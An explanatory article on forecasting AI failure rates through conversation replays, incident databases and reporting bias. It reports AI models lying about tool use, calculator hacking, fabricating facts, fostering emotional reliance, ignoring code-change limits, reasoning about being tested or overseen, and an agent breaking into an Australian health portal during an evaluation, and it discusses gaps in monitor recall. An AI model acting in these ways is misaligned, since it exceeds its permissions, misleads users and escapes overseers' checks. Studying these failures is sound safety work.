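| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

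The forecast that lying about tools would triple was a success, and assuming no change would have missed the increase. But the five forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were all too low. The worst was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. The error for emotional reliance was smaller but may matter more, because a developer relying on the forecast would have expected a slight fall, while the rate rose to two and a half times its old level.

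### Predicting increases and decreases

A developer may care more about whether a failure is about to become more common than about its exact rate. To forecast this, the team replayed the old conversations with both the old and the new model and compared the failure rates. Any distortion that affects both replays equally cancels out in the comparison.

Over the three launches, the nine categories with Challenging Prompts scores give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts for 7. Challenging Prompts did slightly better on the 14 smaller changes, with 9 correct predictions to the replay's 8. In total, the replay was correct for 20 of the 27 changes and Challenging Prompts for 16. Over all 20 categories, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84%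 of the changes of at least a factor of 1.5.

The replay's lead of 12 to 7 is less impressive than it looks, because three of the difficult prompts' six misses come from the same defect. None of the four models had failed a single test prompt on extremist content, so the test predicted no change at each launch, and the researchers counted each prediction as wrong. A test that every model passes is indeed useless for predicting changes, but that is a single weakness in one category. Without extremist content, the replay leads by 9 to 7 on the 10 large changes and by 17 to 16 on all 24.

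Extremist replies are also so rare that some of the recorded changes may be due to chance. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 corresponds to about four cases in 200,000 conversations. Nine of the 13 large changes come from the retrospective forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the replay was right about all four large changes, and the difficult prompts were right about two.

Williams and colleagues also point out that the replay's forecast came closer to GPT-5.4's rate than GPT-5.2's old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. They suggest that the replay has a fixed bias, which matters most when little else changes. However, looking only at the categories that changed most favors the replay, because the old rate is guaranteed to be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them. A developer also can't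 pick out those categories before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 can mislead

Across all 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three launches, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts the common and rare ones roughly in order will have a high correlation, even if it is wrong about every change.

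In this made-up example, each forecast has the wrong direction and is wrong by a factor of four:

| Failure | Old rate | Forecast | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| D | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

The correlation between the forecasts and the new rates is still 0.89 on a logarithmic scale, because A is rare and D is common in both columns.

GPT-5.4's published rates show the same pattern. The replay forecasts correlate with the observed rates at 0.88, but GPT-5.2's old rates, which contain no information about the new model, correlate at 0.87. A fairer measure is the correlation between the forecast change from GPT-5.2's rate and the actual change. It is only 0.39, which could be chance with 20 categories. Leaving out calculator hacking raises it to 0.73, so the replay probably does contain information about change, although a developer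 can't know in advance which forecast to leave out.

### Where the errors came from

A replay can be wrong because its technical setup differs from the real service, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these two errors, Williams and colleagues ran another replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that users had had with GPT-5.4 itself. If the setup were perfect, this replay would reproduce the observed rates, apart from chance. The forecast used users' conversations with GPT-5.2, so the difference between the two replays shows the effect of the changed conversations.

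Suppose a released model fails 40 times per 100,000 turns. Replaying its own conversations gives a rate of 10, so the setup reduces the estimate to a quarter of the true rate. Replaying its predecessor's conversations instead gives 20, so the difference in conversations doubles the estimate. The two errors partly cancel, and the forecast of 20 is half the true rate. Fixing the setup alone would raise the forecast to 80, twice the true rate.

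For GPT-5.4, the setup caused most of the largest errors, including most of the calculator hacking error. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that its software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, a problem it says it has since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, since a web search today may not return what it returned in January.

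This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can repair a setup more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the evidence comes from a launch in which one chatbot replaced a similar one. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts would be as accurate for a new model with very different abilities, since people might use it differently.

Failure rates also drifted while the same model was in use. Among the earlier models, the weekly rate for the typical category varied more within one deployment than the rate changed from one model to the next. The change of model made the bigger difference only for the categories that varied most, roughly the top quarter.

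OpenAI may have caused some of this drift, because it updated ChatGPT's standing instructions and made other adjustments during the deployments. Drift limits the accuracy of any forecast of a single rate. If a failure varies between 20 and 40 per 100,000 over a few months, a forecast of 30 can be right on average and still be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in a given fortnight. The outcomes for GPT-5.4 come from a single fortnight, March 12 to 26. Drift also makes older conversations a poorer guide. The team had drawn its sample from a long period, and later concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

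### Finding unlisted failures

The replay's forecast was worst for calculator hacking, but that behavior is also the team's best evidence that replays can reveal a failure nobody had thought to look for. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated auditor later found it in a simulated deployment of that model, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is only one case, and the behavior was easy to find because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behavior in the whole study.

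For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that real use would contain no new kind of misaligned behavior above a certain rate. The auditor searched about 700,000 real conversations and found none. The rate below which it might have missed something follows from four choices:

- The auditor must have at least 10 examples of a new behavior to be sure of noticing it.
- There are at most 10 new kinds of behavior to find.
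- The chance of missing any of them should be no more than 5%.
- Each kind may therefore have a 0.5% chance of turning up fewer than 10 times.

Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution. If a behavior occurs 20 times per sample on average, about 0.5% of samples will contain fewer than 10 cases. Twenty cases in 700,000 conversations is about 2.9 per 100,000, or 0.003%.

By the rule of three, finding no failures in a sample of this size would give an upper bound of about 0.4 per 100,000 on the rate of one known failure that the grader never misses. The threshold here is about seven times higher because the auditor needs 10 examples and must look for several unknown behaviors at once. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure just below the threshold would occur nearly 3,000 times a day, even if each conversation had only one reply.

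The calculation assumes *perfect recall*, meaning that the auditor never overlooks a behavior that appears at least 10 times. If the auditor needed 100 examples instead, the threshold would rise to about 18 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues have little evidence about the auditor's recall beyond calculator hacking. OpenAI has tested a different monitor, which watches its internal coding agents and rates misconduct from 0 to 4. When the company removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still rated 95% of that category's level-3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed many of these.

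The threshold also applies to every kind of behavior regardless of severity, so a once-in-a-million failure that kills someone would fall far below it. OpenAI says in its announcement that the method, as used in these experiments, can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it recommends adversarial testing for rarer failures.

### Whether replays look like tests

Because the replays start from real conversations, they should give a model little reason to think it is being tested. The team checked this in three ways with GPT-5.2. First, a separate copy of the model classified finished transcripts as real use or a test. The other two checks used monitors to search the model's reasoning, one for statements that its conduct was being tested and the other for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how it is being overseen.

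| | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of conduct | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (conduct tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The gap in the first row is less informative than its size suggests. The traditional tests included school mathematics problems and coding exercises, and the copy of GPT-5.2 seems to have recognized them mostly by their format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. A model can recognize an exam question without changing its behavior. The other rows are more relevant because they measure what the model was thinking about while it worked. Evaluation awareness in the replays was close to its level in real use and far below its level in tests of conduct.

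The model mentioned being tested less often in the replays than in real use. One reply under a forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that models mention being tested when something odd happens, such as a tool returning an error or a file changing since the model last read it. Such surprises occur more often in real use than in a replay without simulated tools. According to the study, unexpected tool failures also often lead to misbehavior, so a replay with too few of them could make a model look better behaved than it is.

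### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because each step can change files or contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model take these steps on real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They tested the new model, GPT-5.5, on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent.

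A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, compared real endings with ones simulated by a model that had no help inventing tool results. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A weak judge would also score about 50%, but this one had easily spotted the unaided simulator, and the team had kept improving its instructions along with the simulator's.

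OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories in these replays, though nearly all of the misconduct was mild. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. For each model, about 1 in 10,000 cases reached level 3 of the severity scale, and none reached level 4.

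To check the setup, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own work with GPT-5.4 and got failure rates close to the real ones. The team did not report how often GPT-5.5 later misbehaved in employees' real work. So there is evidence that the simulated tools are realistic, but no evidence yet that the method can forecast how a new agent will behave.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose contributors used free versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would fail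 less often in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

These are surprisingly good results for conversations that were two or three years old. In a companion piece, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, two of the researchers (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates. That correlation has the same weakness as the 0.91 above, because it mixes common and rare failures. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most a factor of about 11. In about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations, the user wrote only one or two messages, and 3% of the conversations contained only a greeting.

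The forecasts were much worse for six failures involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. Few people used ChatGPT for such tasks when WildChat was collected. Replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 still produced calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although none of the original conversations could have contained it.

An outsider also can't read the private reasoning of most commercial models. When the grader didn't have it, the average error for dishonesty and evasion in the main study rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. In the companion piece, forecasts of one failure, presenting uncertain information as certain, became about three times worse. This makes sense because a grader that sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

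Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge of misconduct. For 11 of these models, the resulting ranking was almost identical to the one from published scores by Petri, the automated testing tool, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something that also governs behavior in dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as giving in too easily. Either way, this is agreement between two tests. OpenAI has no access to the real failure rates of its competitors' models, so the study could not check the full ranking against them.

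### Outside scrutiny and later forecasts

OpenAI ran this study on its own models, using its own graders and conversations that nobody else may read. Outsiders can look up the registered forecasts but have to trust OpenAI's report of the outcomes. There are some reasons to trust it. The team reported that its main hypothesis failed, published the rates for every category, and corrected a typing error that had worked in its favor. But the comparison wouldn't reveal any blind spots that the grader shares with the models it grades.

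As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication or detailed critique. OpenAI's announcement and the forum post both highlight the results for large changes and leave out the failed comparison with GPT-5.2's rates. The forum post also attributes the 92% success rate in predicting direction (12 of 13 changes) to the GPT-5.4 study, although most of those changes come from the earlier launches. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% figure but mentions neither the failed comparison nor the 21-fold error.

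The next test of the method should have been GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI published replay forecasts in April 2026. But OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, that it had changed its replay software too much to compare those forecasts fairly with what happened. The new setup seems more accurate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

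Such changes can greatly affect the published rates. In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would break the harassment policy in 56 of 100,000 turns. In July, it estimated 8.6 for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when it replayed conversations with both models in the new setup, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably comes from the change in how OpenAI measures, though someone comparing the two documents could easily credit it to the model.

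For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about as many violations overall as for GPT-5.5, with sexual content up by 40% and harmful replies about mental health down by roughly 40%. It called a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't adjust for the number of categories. With ten categories, about one would pass that test by chance even if nothing had changed. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such forecasts checkable in future system cards, which would require it to keep running the old measurements alongside any improved ones.

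## What incident records leave out

OpenAI could check its replay forecasts because it could grade its own users' conversations. Outsiders mostly have to rely on public incident databases, and the share of failures those databases record varies by type of failure and by company.

On average, the number of incidents in a record depends on three quantities:

**expected recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability**

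The *reporting probability* is the chance that a failure ends up in the record. Suppose two chatbots have 10 million conversations each. The first fails once in 100,000 conversations, or 100 times, and the second fails once in 200,000, or 50 times. If 2% of the first chatbot's failures reach a database and 10% of the second's do, perhaps because journalists write about the second one more, the database will contain about 2 incidents for the first and 5 for the second, and the safer chatbot will appear to fail two and a half times as often.

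A count of 5 in an incident database could come from a rare failure that people usually report or a common one that they rarely report, and the database alone isn't enough to tell which. Comparisons over time are somewhat safer, because the probability that a failure is reported cancels out if it stays the same. If a chatbot's recorded incidents double while its use stays the same, its failure rate may have doubled. But the count could also double because the press became more interested in AI and reported a larger share of failures.

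### From a failure to a database entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. If a chatbot encourages a distressed woman to hurt herself and she does, the incident could still be missing from the database because it failed to pass one of these filters.

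1. Detection: someone has to notice that she is hurt.
2. Attribution: she or her family must suspect that the chatbot contributed.
3. Recording: evidence has to survive, which it may not if she deleted the conversation.
4. Disclosure: someone with the evidence has to tell a journalist, a court or the public.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the resulting report.
6. Scope: the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

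The chances of passing these six filters multiply. If half the cases that reach each filter pass it, 1 in 64 ends up in the database. If cases of one kind of harm are twice as likely as cases of another to pass each filter, they are 64 times as likely to end up there.

Incident records are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who can get public attention, especially if AI is obviously involved. A fatal crash of a driverless car is a good example, because a regulator will investigate it. Slow harms spread over many people tend to go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

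Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from two databases that define an incident as a single event. They point out that this definition makes the databases unlikely to include harms that build up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking.

Many failures are never recorded because users don't notice them. A user who is told that the model looked up a train time, when it didn't, usually has no way of knowing.

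The way each database collects reports also affects its counts. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the submissions. Its coverage therefore depends partly on what a fairly small group of people reads. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news automatically and uses language models to sort it. It listed 9,218 incidents, but it groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit that makes the news months after an injury can count as a second incident.

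Developers rarely add their own account of an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that since the AI Incident Database's editors began collecting public responses from the company or person responsible, 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from the failure rate in conversations where people in the United States sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these conversations a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

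Researchers found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries were suicides. Of the 2025 entries, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were broader stories, such as one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Depending on how many people the broader stories cover, the 12 entries represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

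The researchers then estimated the true numbers from other sources. They scaled up ChatGPT's weekly users to cover all chatbots in the United States, which gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to every month to estimate how many users had such conversations, then multiplied the result by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's own tests.

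| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

By this estimate, harm per conversation fell to about 55% of its former level, but total harm rose because the number of conversations tripled. Someone who looked only at the database would think chatbots had become much more dangerous.

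The estimates depend on many assumptions:

- Other companies' chatbots had the same share of users at risk as ChatGPT, and the same share of harmful replies.
- The 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, held throughout both years and in the United States as well as elsewhere.
- Conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent are as common as conversations in which people seek help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
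- Each user at risk had one such conversation a week.
- About 18% of ChatGPT's users were in the United States, each company's share of web traffic matched its share of users, and the number of users followed a straight line between the published figures.
- Everyone used ChatGPT's default model, which gave undesired replies 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.
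- Models replied to ordinary users as they did in OpenAI's tests, which used difficult conversations.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Failure rates can be far higher on difficult prompts than in ordinary use, as OpenAI's harassment estimates for GPT-5.5 suggest. If real users got harmful replies about self-harm 100 times less often than in the tests, the 4 million conversations would fall to 40,000. The 0.55 figure would still hold if the test rates were too high by the same factor in both years.

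The estimate takes its failure rates from OpenAI's tests, so it assumes that those tests predict what happens in real use and can't show whether they do. The average could also hide a worsening problem among teenagers. They feature in most of the prominent suicide cases and are drawn to apps with chatbot characters, and Mengesha and colleagues had no separate failure rates for those apps.

After allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the researchers gave a weight of only 59% to the conclusion that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. They gave 10% to both having risen and 32% to the trend being too unclear to classify.

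### Finding what one looks for

A developer who sees a worrying test result will probably watch for that failure after release. She will then find a larger share of the failures her tests predicted than of those they missed, so the tests will seem to predict better than they do. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. In medicine, it arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the follow-up examination that would reveal the disease.

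Suppose a developer tests for 20 kinds of failure, and the tests flag 10 of them as likely. After release, 5 of the flagged kinds occur and so do 5 of the others, so the flagged kinds were no more likely to occur. But she has built monitors for the flagged kinds, and these detect 4 of the 5 that occur. She learns of only 1 of the other 5, from a user's complaint. Her records therefore show that 4 of the 10 flagged kinds occurred, compared with 1 of the 10 others. From these records, the tests also seem to have predicted 80% of the kinds of failure that occurred, when they predicted only 50%.

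She can avoid the bias by searching equally hard for both groups, for example by having the same graders check a random sample of conversations for all 20 kinds of failure. But this only finds kinds she has already thought of, so she also needs an open-ended search like the one in OpenAI's replay study.

A failure can go unrecorded for a long time until somebody looks for it, as a break-in at an Australian government website shows. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data about Australia's public health insurance, and read files that weren't public. The agent had been researching medical spending as part of an internal evaluation, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The failure therefore happened during testing rather than public use, but it still had to pass through the same filters before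 anyone outside could count it.

Emails and text messages that the government released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarizes, show when each step happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) gives the date of the public announcement. The dates are in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
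|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| September 24 | The government tells the public | 97 |

The government's systems hadn't detected the break-in. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without that review, the incident might never have been recorded. OpenAI then took another month to notify the agency, and did so through a public inbox for tips about security flaws. After the agency confirmed the flaw, its security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

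Delays like this make new models look safer than old ones. Suppose a model and its successor each cause 20 incidents per quarter, of which 5 become public by the end of the quarter and a total of 15 within a year. At the end of the successor's first quarter, the public record contains 5 of its incidents and 15 from the old model's use in the same quarter a year earlier. The successor appears to have caused a third as many incidents only because its incidents have had less time to become public.

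### Estimating the missing incidents from two databases

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is *capture-recapture*. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites uses of it in medicine, including a study that estimated how many cases a cancer registry had missed. With two lists of incidents, the estimate is

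**total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) ÷ incidents on both lists**

Suppose database A has 200 incidents, database B has 300, and 60 are in both. B then contains 30% of A's incidents. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. Together the two databases contain 440 different incidents, so the other 560 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that an incident in A is no more likely than any other to be in B. This is clearly false for AI incident databases, because they draw on much of the same news coverage. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 incidents make the news. Each database records 90 of those 100 and none of the other 900, and 81 incidents are in both. The formula then gives a total of 90 × 90 ÷ 81, or 100, which leaves out the 900 incidents that didn't make the news.

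The estimate can also be too high. This happens if A mostly covers news in English and B news in Chinese, because few incidents will be in both. It also happens if nobody notices that two entries describe the same event. In the first example, overlooking half of the 60 shared incidents would double the estimate to 2,000.

Aviation accident researchers have run into the same problem. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes an earlier plan to use capture-recapture to estimate how many accidents were missing from a large combined dataset. The researchers dropped the plan because the dataset already included the two lists they meant to compare it with. They add that adjusting statistically for this dependence would not fix the method.

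### What drug-safety reports can and can't show

Drug regulators have dealt with incomplete records for much longer. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, but reporting is usually voluntary. A review cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* put underreporting at up to 94% when measured against closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices, which would mean as few as 60 reports for every 1,000 reactions.

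Regulators can't correct for missing reports by multiplying every count by the same factor, because the reporting probability varies too much. Even severe reactions often go unreported. Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and only 4% of them reached the national monitoring program. At one Australian center, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. A national program and one center aren't directly comparable, but if two drugs each caused 100 severe reactions and people reported them at these two rates, one drug would have 4 reports and the other about 72.

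Reporting also changes over time. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* reports that submissions to the European Union's database rose after legal changes took effect in 2012, apparently mainly because patients and other non-professionals reported more reactions that weren't serious. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* adds that the numbers can also be affected by media attention and by how new a drug is (the Weber effect). It concludes that nobody can work out how much each influence contributes. A newly released chatbot might also attract extra reports, which would partly offset the effect of delays.

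One advantage drug researchers have over people who study AI incidents is that they often know how much a drug is used. The German study of children could compare reports with the number of prescriptions paid for by public health insurers, which cover about 90% of the population. No similar public figures exist for most uses of AI.

Drug safety researchers can directly measure the reporting probability, the chance that a reaction gets reported. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared the reports per 10,000 daily doses of two eye medicines with the reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. An AI developer could make a similar comparison. If graders find 50 failures in a random sample of 100,000 conversations, and users complain about 1 failure per 100,000,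 the reporting probability is about 2%. But if a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 would almost certainly contain no cases to compare with the complaints.

### What 1,331 incidents involving children say about benchmarks

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI incidents involving children. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents, 86% of them from the OECD's monitor, and assigns each a single main cause. In 59% of cases, the main cause was how people or institutions had deployed the system, for example in an unsuitable setting. Misuse accounted for 22%, the model's own behavior for 15%, and privacy failures for 4%.

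Two members of the team coded the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. The researchers measured the coders' initial agreement with statistics on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On a random sample of 150 incidents, agreement was 0.73 for the kind of harm, 0.67 for the cause, and 0.58 for whether to flag a case because the reports didn't confirm that the harm had occurred. By the usual convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional.

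The 15% figure also depends on how the researchers classified incidents. In one case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. The researchers blamed a design that encourages people to rely on a chatbot or treat it as human, which they count as a deployment failure. There were 146 incidents of this type. Attributing all of them mainly to the chatbots' replies instead would raise the model's share from 15% to 26%.

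Jiao and colleagues counted incidents and, as they state, didn't test any hypotheses. Despite the study's title, they didn't compare incidents with benchmark scores, so the study can't show how often models with good scores cause harm, or whether better scores go with fewer incidents. To find out, researchers would need to know which model was involved in each incident, how it scored, and how many children used it. The databases are a poor source of these details. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs and system documentation so that investigators can request them after an incident.

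The cases do show that some harms lie outside what many tests measure. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so a test of how a model treats its users would have missed the harm to them. In the Character.AI case, the researchers argue that the whole relationship could end in harm without any single reply breaking a rule. A test that grades one reply at a time could miss that too, but it could still predict the failures it was designed for well.

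### What companies have to report

New laws require some incident reports, but most won't become public. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide or deploy high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, although its rules for these systems take effect in stages. Companies that provide the riskiest general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish these reports, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

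California's law requires only a handful of developers of the most advanced models to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and cases where they lose control of a model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires the companies to disclose these incidents publicly. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. The California and New York laws probably don't require reports about a chatbot that often gives users false information, or about a single suicide after months of conversations with one.

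Companies listed on US stock exchanges also have to tell investors about significant risks. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents. In 1,901 of them, a company involved had published financial filings both before and after the incident. The companies had reported only 33 of these 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. For half of the 1,901, the company's filings hadn't mentioned that kind of risk before or after the incident. Private companies don't make such filings, so the study excluded OpenAI, although Alphabet was the only listed company linked to more incidents.

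Insurers want better records because they need to set prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes people from insurance companies, universities and AI developers, recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. It also proposes a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modeled on NASA's system for aviation, and a shared database for insurers that would include private information from their customers. It advises insurers to work with AI developers to track how much each customer uses AI, which would help insurers turn incident counts into failure rates.

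## When the users change

A developer who knows exactly how many times each model failed and how much people used it can still misjudge which is safer, because some users cause far more failures than others. Suppose an old model fails once per million conversations with ordinary users and 100 times per million with hostile users, who try to make it fail. A new model halves both rates, but hostile users account for 30% of its conversations, up from 10% for the old model.

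| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million conversations, ordinary users | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failures per million conversations, hostile users | 100 | 50 |
| Hostile share of conversations | 10% | 30% |
| Failures per million conversations, all users | 10.9 | 15.35 |

The old model's overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, and the new model's is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 50 = 15.35. The new model fails half as often with either kind of user, but its overall rate is 41% higher.

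This is an example of *confounding*, in which something other than the models, here the kind of user, makes their results differ. Statisticians call it *Simpson's paradox* when the overall comparison is the reverse of the comparison within every group. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains the paradox as a misreading of weighted averages. In one example, a hospital has death rates of 60% and 20% for two groups of patients. Its overall rate is 50%, rather than the simple average of 40%, because three-quarters of its patients are in the first group.

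### Why the mix of users changes

Williams and colleagues warn that new applications, new tools, world events and the seasons can change what people ask, although changes in users' conversations weren't the main source of error in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts.

New features bring new kinds of requests. After OpenAI released an image tool in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). People also move their work from one product to another. Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) found that since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% in its chatbot and risen by 14% among programs that call its models directly. A failure that mostly affects code could therefore have become rarer in the chatbot even if the model had not improved.

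The people using chatbots have changed too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that use was growing faster in lower-income countries and that messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to more than 70% of the total. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. New users can change the failure rate even if none of them are hostile. Burmese is among the languages with the fastest-growing share of users, so if a model gives worse medical advice in Burmese than in English, its overall record will get worse as more Burmese speakers join.

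Some changes in use follow the calendar. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to winter holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. Anthropic's June report (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical advice. If a failure occurred only in personal conversations, in 10 per million of them, the overall rate would be 3.5 per million on weekdays and nearly 5 per million at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

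When several models are available, people choose different ones for different tasks. On Anthropic's chatbot, people used Opus, the company's most capable class of model at the time, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. A comparison of failures between Opus and a cheaper model would therefore partly reflect differences between programming and teaching.

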